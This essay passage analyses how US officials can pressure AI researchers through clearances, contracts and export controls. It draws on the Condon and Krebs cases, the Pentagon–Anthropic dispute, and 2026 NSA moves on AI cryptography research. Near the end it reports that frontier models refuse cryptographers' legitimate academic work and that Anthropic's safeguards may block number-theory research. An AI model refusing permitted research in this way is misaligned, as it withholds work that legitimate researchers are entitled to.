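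If AI models could do most of a researcher's work, the government would need her less. Los Alamos wanted Hans Bethe's help with the hydrogen bomb, and he kept his clearance after criticising the weapon in public. An agency with such models would lose much less by excluding a critic. It would also have less reason to compel a reluctant researcher, because a model could do the work she refused or did badly. Companies own the models and the computing the agency would need, so it would have more reason to press them than the individual researcher. But it might still want to silence her, since someone who knows a program from the inside can embarrass the agency long after it stops needing her work.

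## Pressure on researchers through their employers

Officials may be able to pressure a researcher through her employer even if she could easily do without her clearance. A private job protects her only as long as the company would rather keep her than please the government. This is the first main objection to the argument that clearance leverage has weakened, and it has some force because most of the frontier labs sell to the Pentagon.

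### Why a company might drop someone

A company needs its own government approval, called a *facility clearance*, before it can do classified work. Under the federal rules for contractors, it needs a sponsor to apply, either a government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance and wants its help with classified work. Officials then examine who owns and runs the company and whether foreigners could influence it. The senior manager, the security officer and the person in charge of detecting insider threats must all hold personal clearances. Other executives and directors don't need clearances if the company formally excludes them from classified information.

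A senior manager who loses a clearance endangers all of the company's classified business, and the company has to replace them. An ordinary researcher who loses one endangers less of that business, but a contract may depend on her skills, and clearing a replacement can take most of a year. The company must also report damaging information about its cleared employees to the government.

If officials only withdraw her clearance, the company can easily move her to uncleared work, where she is as useful as before. It has a reason to dismiss her only if it expects officials to penalize it for keeping her, for example by giving contracts to its rivals or opening an investigation. Officials could do either even if she had never held a clearance.

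This threat is stronger when officials can endanger more of a lab's revenue. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a lab makes $50 million a year from defence work and believes that keeping an outspoken researcher adds 4 percentage points to its chance of losing that money. Keeping her then costs the lab an average of $2 million a year. A star researcher may well be worth that much more than her pay, but most engineers probably aren't. If officials could endanger $2 billion of revenue with the same probability, keeping her would cost $80 million, and hardly anyone's job would be safe.

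### Edward Condon at Corning

Edward Condon, the physicist who pressed Oppenheimer to make amends to Bernard Peters, ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, until 1951. He then became research director at Corning Glass for a salary of $35,000 and a bonus of $10,000, about three times his government pay. Judged by income, he had already found an excellent alternative to government work.

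In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", though the AEC renewed his clearance that July. The committee repeatedly postponed his hearing and first questioned him in September 1952. In AIP's *Interview of Edward Condon by Charles Weiner* (1973), he recalled that Corning, his employer, paid a lawyer $10,000 for the one-day hearing and was willing to help him in every way except publicly. The committee then declared him unfit for any post that required a clearance. *AAI Protesting the Politicization of Science* (Peery and Emrich, 2013) points out that this had no legal force, because agencies, not Congress, granted clearances.

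In the spring of 1954 a board of military officers and a civilian heard Condon's case for two days, and that July he got his clearance. In October, shortly before the midterm elections, a newspaper found out. The Navy Secretary announced at a press conference that he was suspending the clearance for further review. Vice President Nixon, while campaigning, apparently hinted to reporters that he was responsible, which the Navy Secretary denied. The Pentagon's lawyer proposed to hear the whole case again before a new board. Condon, who had already been through several hearings, withdrew his application instead.

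Condon may not have needed the clearance. Peery and Emrich write that he had applied for it to work on a Navy contract. Condon remembered Corning doing almost no classified work, apart from some optical glass for spy-plane lenses in another part of the company. When he came back with his clearance in July and asked to see the secrets, his colleagues told him there weren't any. Both accounts could be true if the Navy work was still a prospect. But Corning's management thought that a research director ought to be cleared as a matter of policy, so he left.

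Corning gave him a consulting contract, and he was still working there about four weeks a year in 1973. But he had trouble finding a new full-time job. New York University was about to make him head of its physics department in March 1955 when, by his account, a government official told one of the trustees that the university would lose all its federal support if it hired him. The chancellor dropped the appointment. The following year the University of Pennsylvania's physicists tried to get him a professorship, and a trustee who held a senior post in the Navy made a similar threat. Washington University in St. Louis hired him in 1956 as head of its physics department.

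Condon told this story almost twenty years later and had heard about the threats secondhand. He acknowledged that the one against New York University might have been empty. But an empty threat would have worked just as well if the trustees believed it. His clearance had nothing to do with teaching physics, but it mattered to both universities because they depended on federal money.

### Chris Krebs at SentinelOne

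Chris Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian computer networks, until President Trump fired him in November 2020 for rejecting the claim that the election had been stolen. By 2025 he was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. On 9 April 2025, in the memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", while officials reviewed them. He also ordered the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to investigate what Krebs had done in government.

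The company had little to lose from the suspensions. SentinelOne's *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) said that fewer than 10 employees had clearances and predicted no material effect on the business. The company had more than 2,700 employees at the end of April, according to its *Q1 FY26 Form 10-Q*. Its shares fell 7 percent the day after the memorandum, but it later reported that revenue in the quarter to October was 23 percent higher than a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster without the memorandum, but the company's prediction seems to have been about right.

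Krebs resigned within a week. Warminsky's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’* reports that he told colleagues the dispute would need all his attention. The company described the resignation as a personal decision. No public evidence shows that executives encouraged him to go, though they may have. The investigation continued after he left. In May the Department of Homeland Security told CBS News that he was "under active investigation by law enforcement agencies" and had therefore lost his membership of Global Entry, a scheme that speeds travellers through border checks.

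Krebs faced a kind of pressure that Condon had not, because cleared employees at SentinelOne had their clearances suspended just for working at the same company as him. If they expected to get their clearances back sooner once he left, they had a reason to want him gone, and he may have felt obliged to leave for their sake.

Most of the industry kept quiet. Reuters asked 33 of the largest American cybersecurity companies and three trade groups to comment, and only one trade group did, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025). An executive who would not be named asked what officials would do to people like him if they were willing to crush Krebs. Organizations can have many reasons to ignore a reporter's question, so the lack of response does not show that all 35 were afraid. But some individuals did protest publicly. IT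 Brew's *After being targeted by Trump administration Chris Krebs strikes out* (2025) quotes Alex Stamos, who had founded a consulting firm with Krebs and also worked at SentinelOne, and Katie Moussouris, the head of a small security company.

Condon and Krebs could both have done their jobs without access to classified information. In the model used earlier, C − U was close to zero for each of them, and almost all of the loss came from S, the spillover harm. Their employers did little classified work, which protected the companies' business but not the two men. Officials and politicians attacked both men in public, and Krebs also faced a federal investigation. Judging the risk to each man only by how much cleared work he did would have made it look small.

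Condon and Krebs were prominent men with political enemies, and their cases are well known because they went badly. When a company quietly moves an engineer to another team after she loses her clearance, the case is unlikely to be written about. The two cases show that officials can seriously harm someone who hardly needs a clearance, but not how often this happens to little-known researchers.

Krebs compared his treatment with the administration's campaign against large law firms. In the spring of 2025 Trump issued orders against several firms that had employed or represented his opponents. The orders suspended their lawyers' clearances and threatened their clients' government contracts. Nine firms made deals with the White House, while four others sued and won in the trial courts. Few of these firms' lawyers did classified work, so the threat to their clients probably frightened the firms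 much more than the loss of the clearances did.

### What the frontier labs have at stake

Most frontier labs depend on the government for very little of their income. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years. In February 2026 the company announced that its sales were running at $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount over two years, it would have supplied about 0.7 percent of sales at that rate. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, so the Pentagon's share would have been similar there, and it would have been negligible at Google.

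The labs don't publish how many of their employees hold clearances. The share is probably small, since so many of their researchers are foreigners. But some cleared employees have important jobs. When OpenAI described its agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026, it listed cleared engineers and safety researchers among its safeguards. They would work with the military and help check how it used the models.

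This arrangement gives officials a way to weaken the safeguard. If a cleared safety researcher objected to something she saw, they could withdraw her clearance, and OpenAI could replace her only with someone else the government had cleared. She would still have a well-paid job, but she might keep an objection to herself so that she could stay in the one place where it could make a difference, much as Oppenheimer seems to have protected his access.

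The labs have far more to lose indirectly. Many of their customers are defence contractors or sell to them, and the big cloud companies that supply their computing power also have large military contracts. If the government could make these companies choose between the Pentagon and a lab, it would endanger much more than 1 percent of the lab's revenue. The government tried something close to this against Anthropic in 2026.

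### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the history, as the federal appeals court in Washington later described it in an opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept that language.

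Amodei refused on the 26th and published a statement describing the threats. The Pentagon had said it might stop using Claude, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the last two made little sense together, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

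The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to accept its orders and fill them first. It was doubtful that this power extended to making a company change its terms or retrain its model. Even if it did, Anthropic's engineers could have resigned rather than do the work, because the act's priority rules exclude employment contracts.

The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic instead. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal measures were narrower. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain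 risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the restrictions covered the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, so contractors could still use it for other tasks, such as writing advertisements.

Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, depending on how many customers they scared away. The company had an interest in giving a high estimate. It may have lost contracts because of the blacklisting, but it clearly wasn't crippled. By April its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year, over twice the February rate.

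Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed the kind of risk the law covers.

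On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence that they are hostile, and that he skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to a rehearing, the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude under the law that the appeals court considered.

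This pressure came through contracts rather than clearances. The Pentagon made a finding about a product and did not accuse any employee of being untrustworthy. An Anthropic engineer working on a classified project would still have lost her access when the project ended, but she would have kept her reputation and her job. Contract pressure can therefore end a whole team's cleared work while doing each member very little harm.

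As far as the public accounts show, the Pentagon wanted different contract terms from Anthropic and didn't ask it to dismiss or silence anyone. The dispute therefore supports only the first half of the objection, that the government can punish a lab severely for displeasing it. The objection also requires the lab to pass the pressure on to its researchers, and Anthropic had little reason to do that, because a researcher there who criticised autonomous weapons in public was agreeing with the chief executive.

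A researcher at a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms would be in a more awkward position, because the same criticism would embarrass her employer in front of a customer that had just shown what it could do to a supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If that is right, the ruling will make other labs more cautious, and their managers may start to worry about what employees write online, even without instruction from an official.

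### When staff refuse together

Employees can also pressure their companies. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and soon after published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

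The protest changed Google's decision, though the contract was small by Google's standards and cost little to give up. The effects of the protest did not last. Other companies took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its software, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

OpenAI's employees won a much bigger dispute in November 2023, though it did not involve the military. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Within days he was chief executive again and most of the directors had left. A lab could hardly ignore such a threat, whatever the government wanted, when nearly all its employees shared one simple demand and another company had offered to hire them all.

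As Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with the Pentagon almost as soon as the deadline passed. Altman said the agreement respected the same limits, but critics doubted that its wording did. A few days later OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance, and Altman admitted the company had rushed the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March.

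In April several hundred Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google still signed an agreement for such work that reportedly covers any lawful government purpose.

These letters did not stop either agreement. They may have helped improve the wording of OpenAI's, but customers and journalists were also criticizing it, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed. Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms without needing a petition to push them. But they knew that many of their researchers had joined because of the company's stance on safety, and some of them might have left if it had given in.

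The share of employees who signed helps to explain why Google listened in 2018 and not in 2026. Nearly 5 percent of the workforce signed the Maven letter. In 2026 less than half a percent of a much larger workforce signed, although many of them worked on Google's most advanced models and would be hard to replace. In 2018 Google mainly stood to lose a small contract by refusing. By 2026 the Pentagon had just shown that it would punish a supplier that refused, and Google knew that its rivals were ready to take the work.

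The protests are better evidence of whether researchers were afraid. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They wrote in a personal capacity but under their own names, while their employers were doing business with the department they opposed. People who expected the Pentagon to end their careers through their employers would probably not have done that. The cybersecurity companies that ignored Reuters a year earlier had behaved quite differently.

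People who sign a court brief are not a random sample. Dean is so valuable to Google that it would tolerate a lot of pressure from officials to keep him, but a junior engineer on a temporary visa could not count on the same support. Joining thirty colleagues is also safer than speaking alone, as it was for the scientists at Los Alamos who defended Oppenheimer.

Collective refusal works best against a project that many employees would have to work on, because each of them has a personal reason to object. A researcher whom officials single out can expect less help from her colleagues, who would have to risk their own positions for her. The company could also weaken their case by offering her a different job at the same pay. Krebs was in a worse position, because a transfer within SentinelOne would not have ended the investigation into him.

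## Could clearances become a condition of private AI research?

On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that the National Security Agency was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography. At present an AI researcher can lose a clearance and still do nearly everything she wants to do at a private lab. Under a rule of this kind, she would be barred from the sensitive cryptography work at any American lab. This makes the objection stronger than the one about pressure on employers, because a researcher can sometimes escape that pressure by finding an employer willing to resist it.

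### The NSA's proposals

Officials and the labs had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

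The Reuters story relied on two anonymous sources. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relays its report that the NSA was also considering limits on how commercial users could search for weaknesses in codes using AI, and wanted to see any significant findings first. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei agrees that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. A lab can legally decline a request, but Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls this one a directive, while adding that the NSA's legal authority is unclear.

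Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Their scope matters most for leverage over scientists. A rule for the few dozen people who study attacks on codes would not affect the rest of a lab. But a model that is very good at mathematics may also be good at breaking codes, so officials could argue that everyone who trains such a model, which could be most of the research staff, is doing sensitive work.

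The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). DiMolfetta notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The NSA's statement is compatible with the Reuters story if officials see the pause as protection against theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption.

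OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". An OpenAI researcher who disagrees can't expect the support that Anthropic's leaders gave their researchers on autonomous weapons.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian may well be right that the United States can't keep a mathematical discovery to itself for long. But his argument is about security, and a rule that fails to stop China could still give officials leverage over researchers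 in the United States who are unwilling to join a foreign company.

Foreign staff would be in the worst position, because the labs would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to Americans. One source said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. Much the same thing happened to David Bohm with his dissertation in 1943.

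### Why private research is not secret already

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the ordinary rules for classification. Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, and its release must be likely to damage national security. Cryptology is a listed subject, but that alone isn't enough. If a mathematician at a frontier lab discovers a faster way to factor large numbers using the company's computers and money, the discovery doesn't belong to the government. Nuclear physicists had no such protection, because Restricted Data was secret from its creation, whoever produced it.

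If a lab's research isn't classified, its researchers have nothing to be cleared for. To screen them this way, the government would have to classify the research first or create a new permit that requires the clearance investigation for unclassified work.

Either method would take time to apply because a first Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, far longer than the 90-day lead that some people think American labs have over Chinese ones. Unless officials issued interim clearances freely, a sudden rule would stop most of the work it covered.

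The courts might also be less deferential than they usually are about clearances. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was vice president of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secrets, and the company, which had no other work for him, dismissed him. He had been earning $18,000 a year and ended up as a draftsman on $4,400. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for him, because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a program that could take away a man's profession on the word of witnesses he could not question. President Eisenhower then issued an order giving contractors' employees better hearings.

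A researcher shut out of private AI work could cite Greene's case. The government would cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the 1988 decision that left clearance decisions largely to the executive. But Egan worked for the Navy at a submarine base, and the government was deciding whom to trust with its own secrets. A company's discovery is harder to describe as the government's own secret. It is uncertain how a court would rule, and the researcher could spend years out of her field waiting for a decision.

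### Ways to close the gap

The simplest way to require clearances is through a contract. If a lab accepts government money, data or computing power on the condition that the government controls the results, officials can classify those results under the ordinary rules. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NSA asked the labs to confine their work on codes to small teams cooperating with the agency. If the NSA shared its own secrets with such a team, the team's members would need clearances, and anything they built on those secrets could also be classified. A company can refuse these terms, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has presumably made refusal look riskier.

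A second possibility is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application, even if no public money paid for it. A secrecy order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. But the law mainly affects people who apply for patents. It gives officials very little power over a lab that keeps its methods as trade secrets or a professor who publishes a theorem without patenting anything.

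Export controls reach further than clearances. When the Commerce Department used them in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from everyone for over two weeks, although the government had not classified anything, cleared anyone or passed a law. The same month, an executive order set up a framework for the government to see top models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the framework.

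VandeHei describes something similar at the NSA, which he says examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the handling of the encryption problem was sensible. Secrecy makes such a system hard to challenge, because a company that has received only a quiet request has no order to take to court.

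These controls would exclude people effectively, but they are poorly suited to disciplining a particular person. A pause, like the export rules, affects critics and loyal employees alike, whereas clearances would let officials treat two colleagues differently. The government would probably need a new statute to get that power over research that a lab funds itself.

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress already required scientists who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins to pass an FBI check, even in private laboratories. The law lists what disqualifies a person, such as a serious criminal record or citizenship of a country that sponsors terrorism. Criticising the government is not on the list. Officials use far more of their own judgment when they decide on a clearance. A permit for AI research might therefore give the government little leverage over scientists or a great deal,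 depending on how Congress wrote the test.

Proposals for a statute are already circulating. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Microsoft's plan would bar companies from AI built to break encryption. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) is more tentative in its summary, which asks for a "conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits, but firmer about making government tests of the most advanced models mandatory "under the rule of law". According to Grubbs, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that government institutions and national laboratories might be the only places allowed to have some of these capabilities. A mathematician who wanted to work on them would then need a government clearance and probably a government-funded job, a position very close to that of reactor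 physicists under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

A law that made privately discovered mathematics secret would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The nearest test came in 1979, when the government sued The Progressive magazine to stop it from publishing an article, written from unclassified sources, on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the nuclear secrecy law could block such an article.

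### The earlier disputes over cryptography

The government tried most of these methods on cryptographers between the late 1970s and the 1990s. Until then the NSA and its foreign counterparts had done nearly all serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and a year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, all without needing clearances.

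In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that publishing cryptography research might break weapons export laws. The cryptographer Martin Hellman was due to attend a conference that autumn with two of his students. On a university lawyer's advice, he presented their papers himself, because a long prosecution could have ruined a young researcher's career. The papers were still published, but the episode shows how a vague threat most affects people without secure jobs. The following year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to make private scholars seek permission before publishing.

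The government also backed down on two secrecy orders in 1978. One covered a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. The other covered a scrambler for voice radio designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order within about two months. It dropped the Seattle order later that year.

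The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a committee of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Many authors sent papers, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. This was probably the most successful of the controls, perhaps because the NSA asked for so little. The 2026 requests to the labs are apparently voluntary too, but they are requests to stop the research itself.

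Export rules did more damage. In the 1990s American companies could generally sell software abroad only with weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. An attacker trying every key would have about a trillion to test. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit encryption that Americans could use at home had 2⁸⁸ times as many.

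Americans found ways around the export rules on encryption and challenged them in court. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program for encrypting email, and someone posted it on the internet in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the code was protected speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but by then the government was already loosening the rules, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of most commercial encryption.

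Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, draws a further lesson from the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held a spare set of keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually abandoned it. Castro argues that rules against looking for weaknesses would leave flaws like this for criminals and foreign spies to find. He adds that the NSA secretly influenced a public standard for generating keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. That gives researchers a reason to distrust a first-look rule, since an agency that breaks codes may prefer to keep a new weakness secret.

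The export controls kept strong encryption out of many products for most of a decade, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys. But the controls failed to keep the knowledge secret or to stop Americans from working on it. A cryptographer needed little more than a salary, a library and an ordinary computer, and companies that wanted to sell online needed strong encryption.

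### Control over the tools

Cryptographers now need access to AI models. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says that colleagues who try to use frontier models for ordinary academic research are now being refused, sometimes for work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced that customers could no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on one of its model families, but conceded that the safeguards might block some legitimate work, including research in number theory.

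That tiny percentage is a poor guide to the harm, because very few of Claude's users are cryptographers. For cryptographers, losing access to a frontier model may come to resemble an experimental physicist losing access to an accelerator in 1953. They can keep working with pen and paper, as Grubbs expects to, while people with better equipment get the results first. They could also use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, though these are some months behind. Physicists had no similar fallback, so the comparison probably overstates cryptographers' dependence.

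The ban applies to everyone, so it gives officials no leverage over anyone in particular. A clearance rule could change that by restoring access to approved researchers, much as Zimmerman's dictator restores liberties to obedient subjects. A cryptographer who wanted to keep that access would have a new reason to be careful about criticising the NSA.

### A government project, or something more gradual

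Cryptography is a small part of AI research, so a rule confined to it would not affect most researchers. Some writers expect the government to go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some kind of government-led AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could be trusted with AI far more capable than people, and that private labs could not protect it from Chinese spies. He imagined a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. The labs might keep their names and shareholders and work with the government much as large defence contractors do. For security, he proposed strict vetting and clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

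If Aschenbrenner is right about the danger, there are good reasons to require clearances. A company can't investigate its staff the way a government can, and a spy who copied a model's weights could undo years of work in an afternoon. Someone who thinks the danger is that serious may reasonably accept some loss of researchers' freedom. But the requirement would also let a few officials decide who may work on a technology this powerful.

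Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), thought a full takeover less likely. They expected the government to add controls one at a time, as national security seemed to require, until it had much of an owner's influence without the cost and legal trouble of ownership. So far, events in 2026 fit their account better than Aschenbrenner's. The government restricted exports, arranged early access to models and asked for a pause, while the companies remained private. This doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's project, since governments sometimes take small steps before a large one.

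Gradual controls may do more than a secret project to turn clearances into leverage over researchers. A secret project would prompt a debate about its powers, and researchers could decide whether to join. Under gradual controls, a researcher might accept one background check to see a dataset and another to test a model, then discover after a few years that her whole job depended on her clearance.

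Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance, has warned that strict security would make it harder to recruit. A clearance rule would exclude most foreign researchers. Others would dislike working without a phone, telling investigators about their friends and asking permission to publish. Supporters of a government project could reply that people joined the wartime bomb project under worse conditions, and that the best computers in the world would strongly attract researchers. Both effects seem real, and which was stronger would depend on how many good jobs remained elsewhere. A government that wanted to make recruitment easier would therefore have a reason to extend the rule to those jobs too.

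### What a clearance rule could make people do

Suppose a mathematician at a frontier lab works on code-breaking, and the government requires a clearance for that work alone. On the invented scale used earlier, her job is worth 310 to her. If she lost her clearance, she could move to other mathematical research at the same lab, which she values at 280. With another 5 for the harm to her reputation, she would lose 35. If speaking publicly gave her an even chance of losing the clearance, her expected loss would be 17.5, so she would still say something that was worth 20 to her. A colleague who cares only about codes might value the other research at 200. He would lose 115 if he lost his clearance, for an expected loss of 57.5, so he would keep quiet.

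If every frontier job required a clearance, changing fields would protect her much less. Her outside option would be only 150, as in the earlier table, and the threat would easily keep her quiet. The government could punish her severely without her employer's help. It could also exclude her from nearly all the work she trained for, which it can't do now.

A broad rule would give officials some power to compel people, as well as to exclude and punish them. Suppose they tell her to work on a weapon or lose her clearance. If all frontier work required a clearance, she would put up with an objection worth up to 160 before resigning quietly, compared with 10 in the earlier example. Someone with a family and unvested shares might put up with more. A broad enough rule could therefore push people who want to stay in the field into a lot of work they object to.

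The power to deny clearances would still depend on a researcher wanting to stay in the field. It could not bring a statistics professor into a weapons project, or keep a researcher who would be content to design hospital software. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, generally prevents the government from punishing people for leaving a job. Aschenbrenner's idea of less freedom to leave would conflict with the amendment if officials tried to force people to keep working, though they could probably restrict where someone worked next.

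Moving abroad would help some researchers. If a foreign lab offered a researcher a job worth 250, officials could make her override an objection worth at most 60. But she would lose 65 by speaking out, including the damage to her reputation, and an even chance of that loss would still keep her from making a remark worth 20. Few labs outside the United States and China have enough computing for frontier work, and allied governments might copy the American rule. Anyone who has held a clearance also remains bound by the nondisclosure agreement for life, so a cryptographer who took up the same problem in Paris could not use anything secret she had learned in California. She would at least be freer to travel than David Bohm was, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the State Department had no authority to refuse citizens passports because of their politics.

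Even a researcher with nowhere else to go could do the work badly. This is especially easy in code-breaking, because most ideas fail and nobody can tell whether a mathematician who found no weakness looked very hard. The government might instead use AI models to search for weaknesses, since Anthropic and OpenAI found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

Students could most easily avoid the rule, because they have not yet specialised. Grubbs expects some of the best young cryptographers to study outside the United States, and those who stayed could choose a branch of computer science that needed no clearance. Researchers already in mid-career when the rule took effect, with skills that only a few laboratories could use, would be the most exposed.
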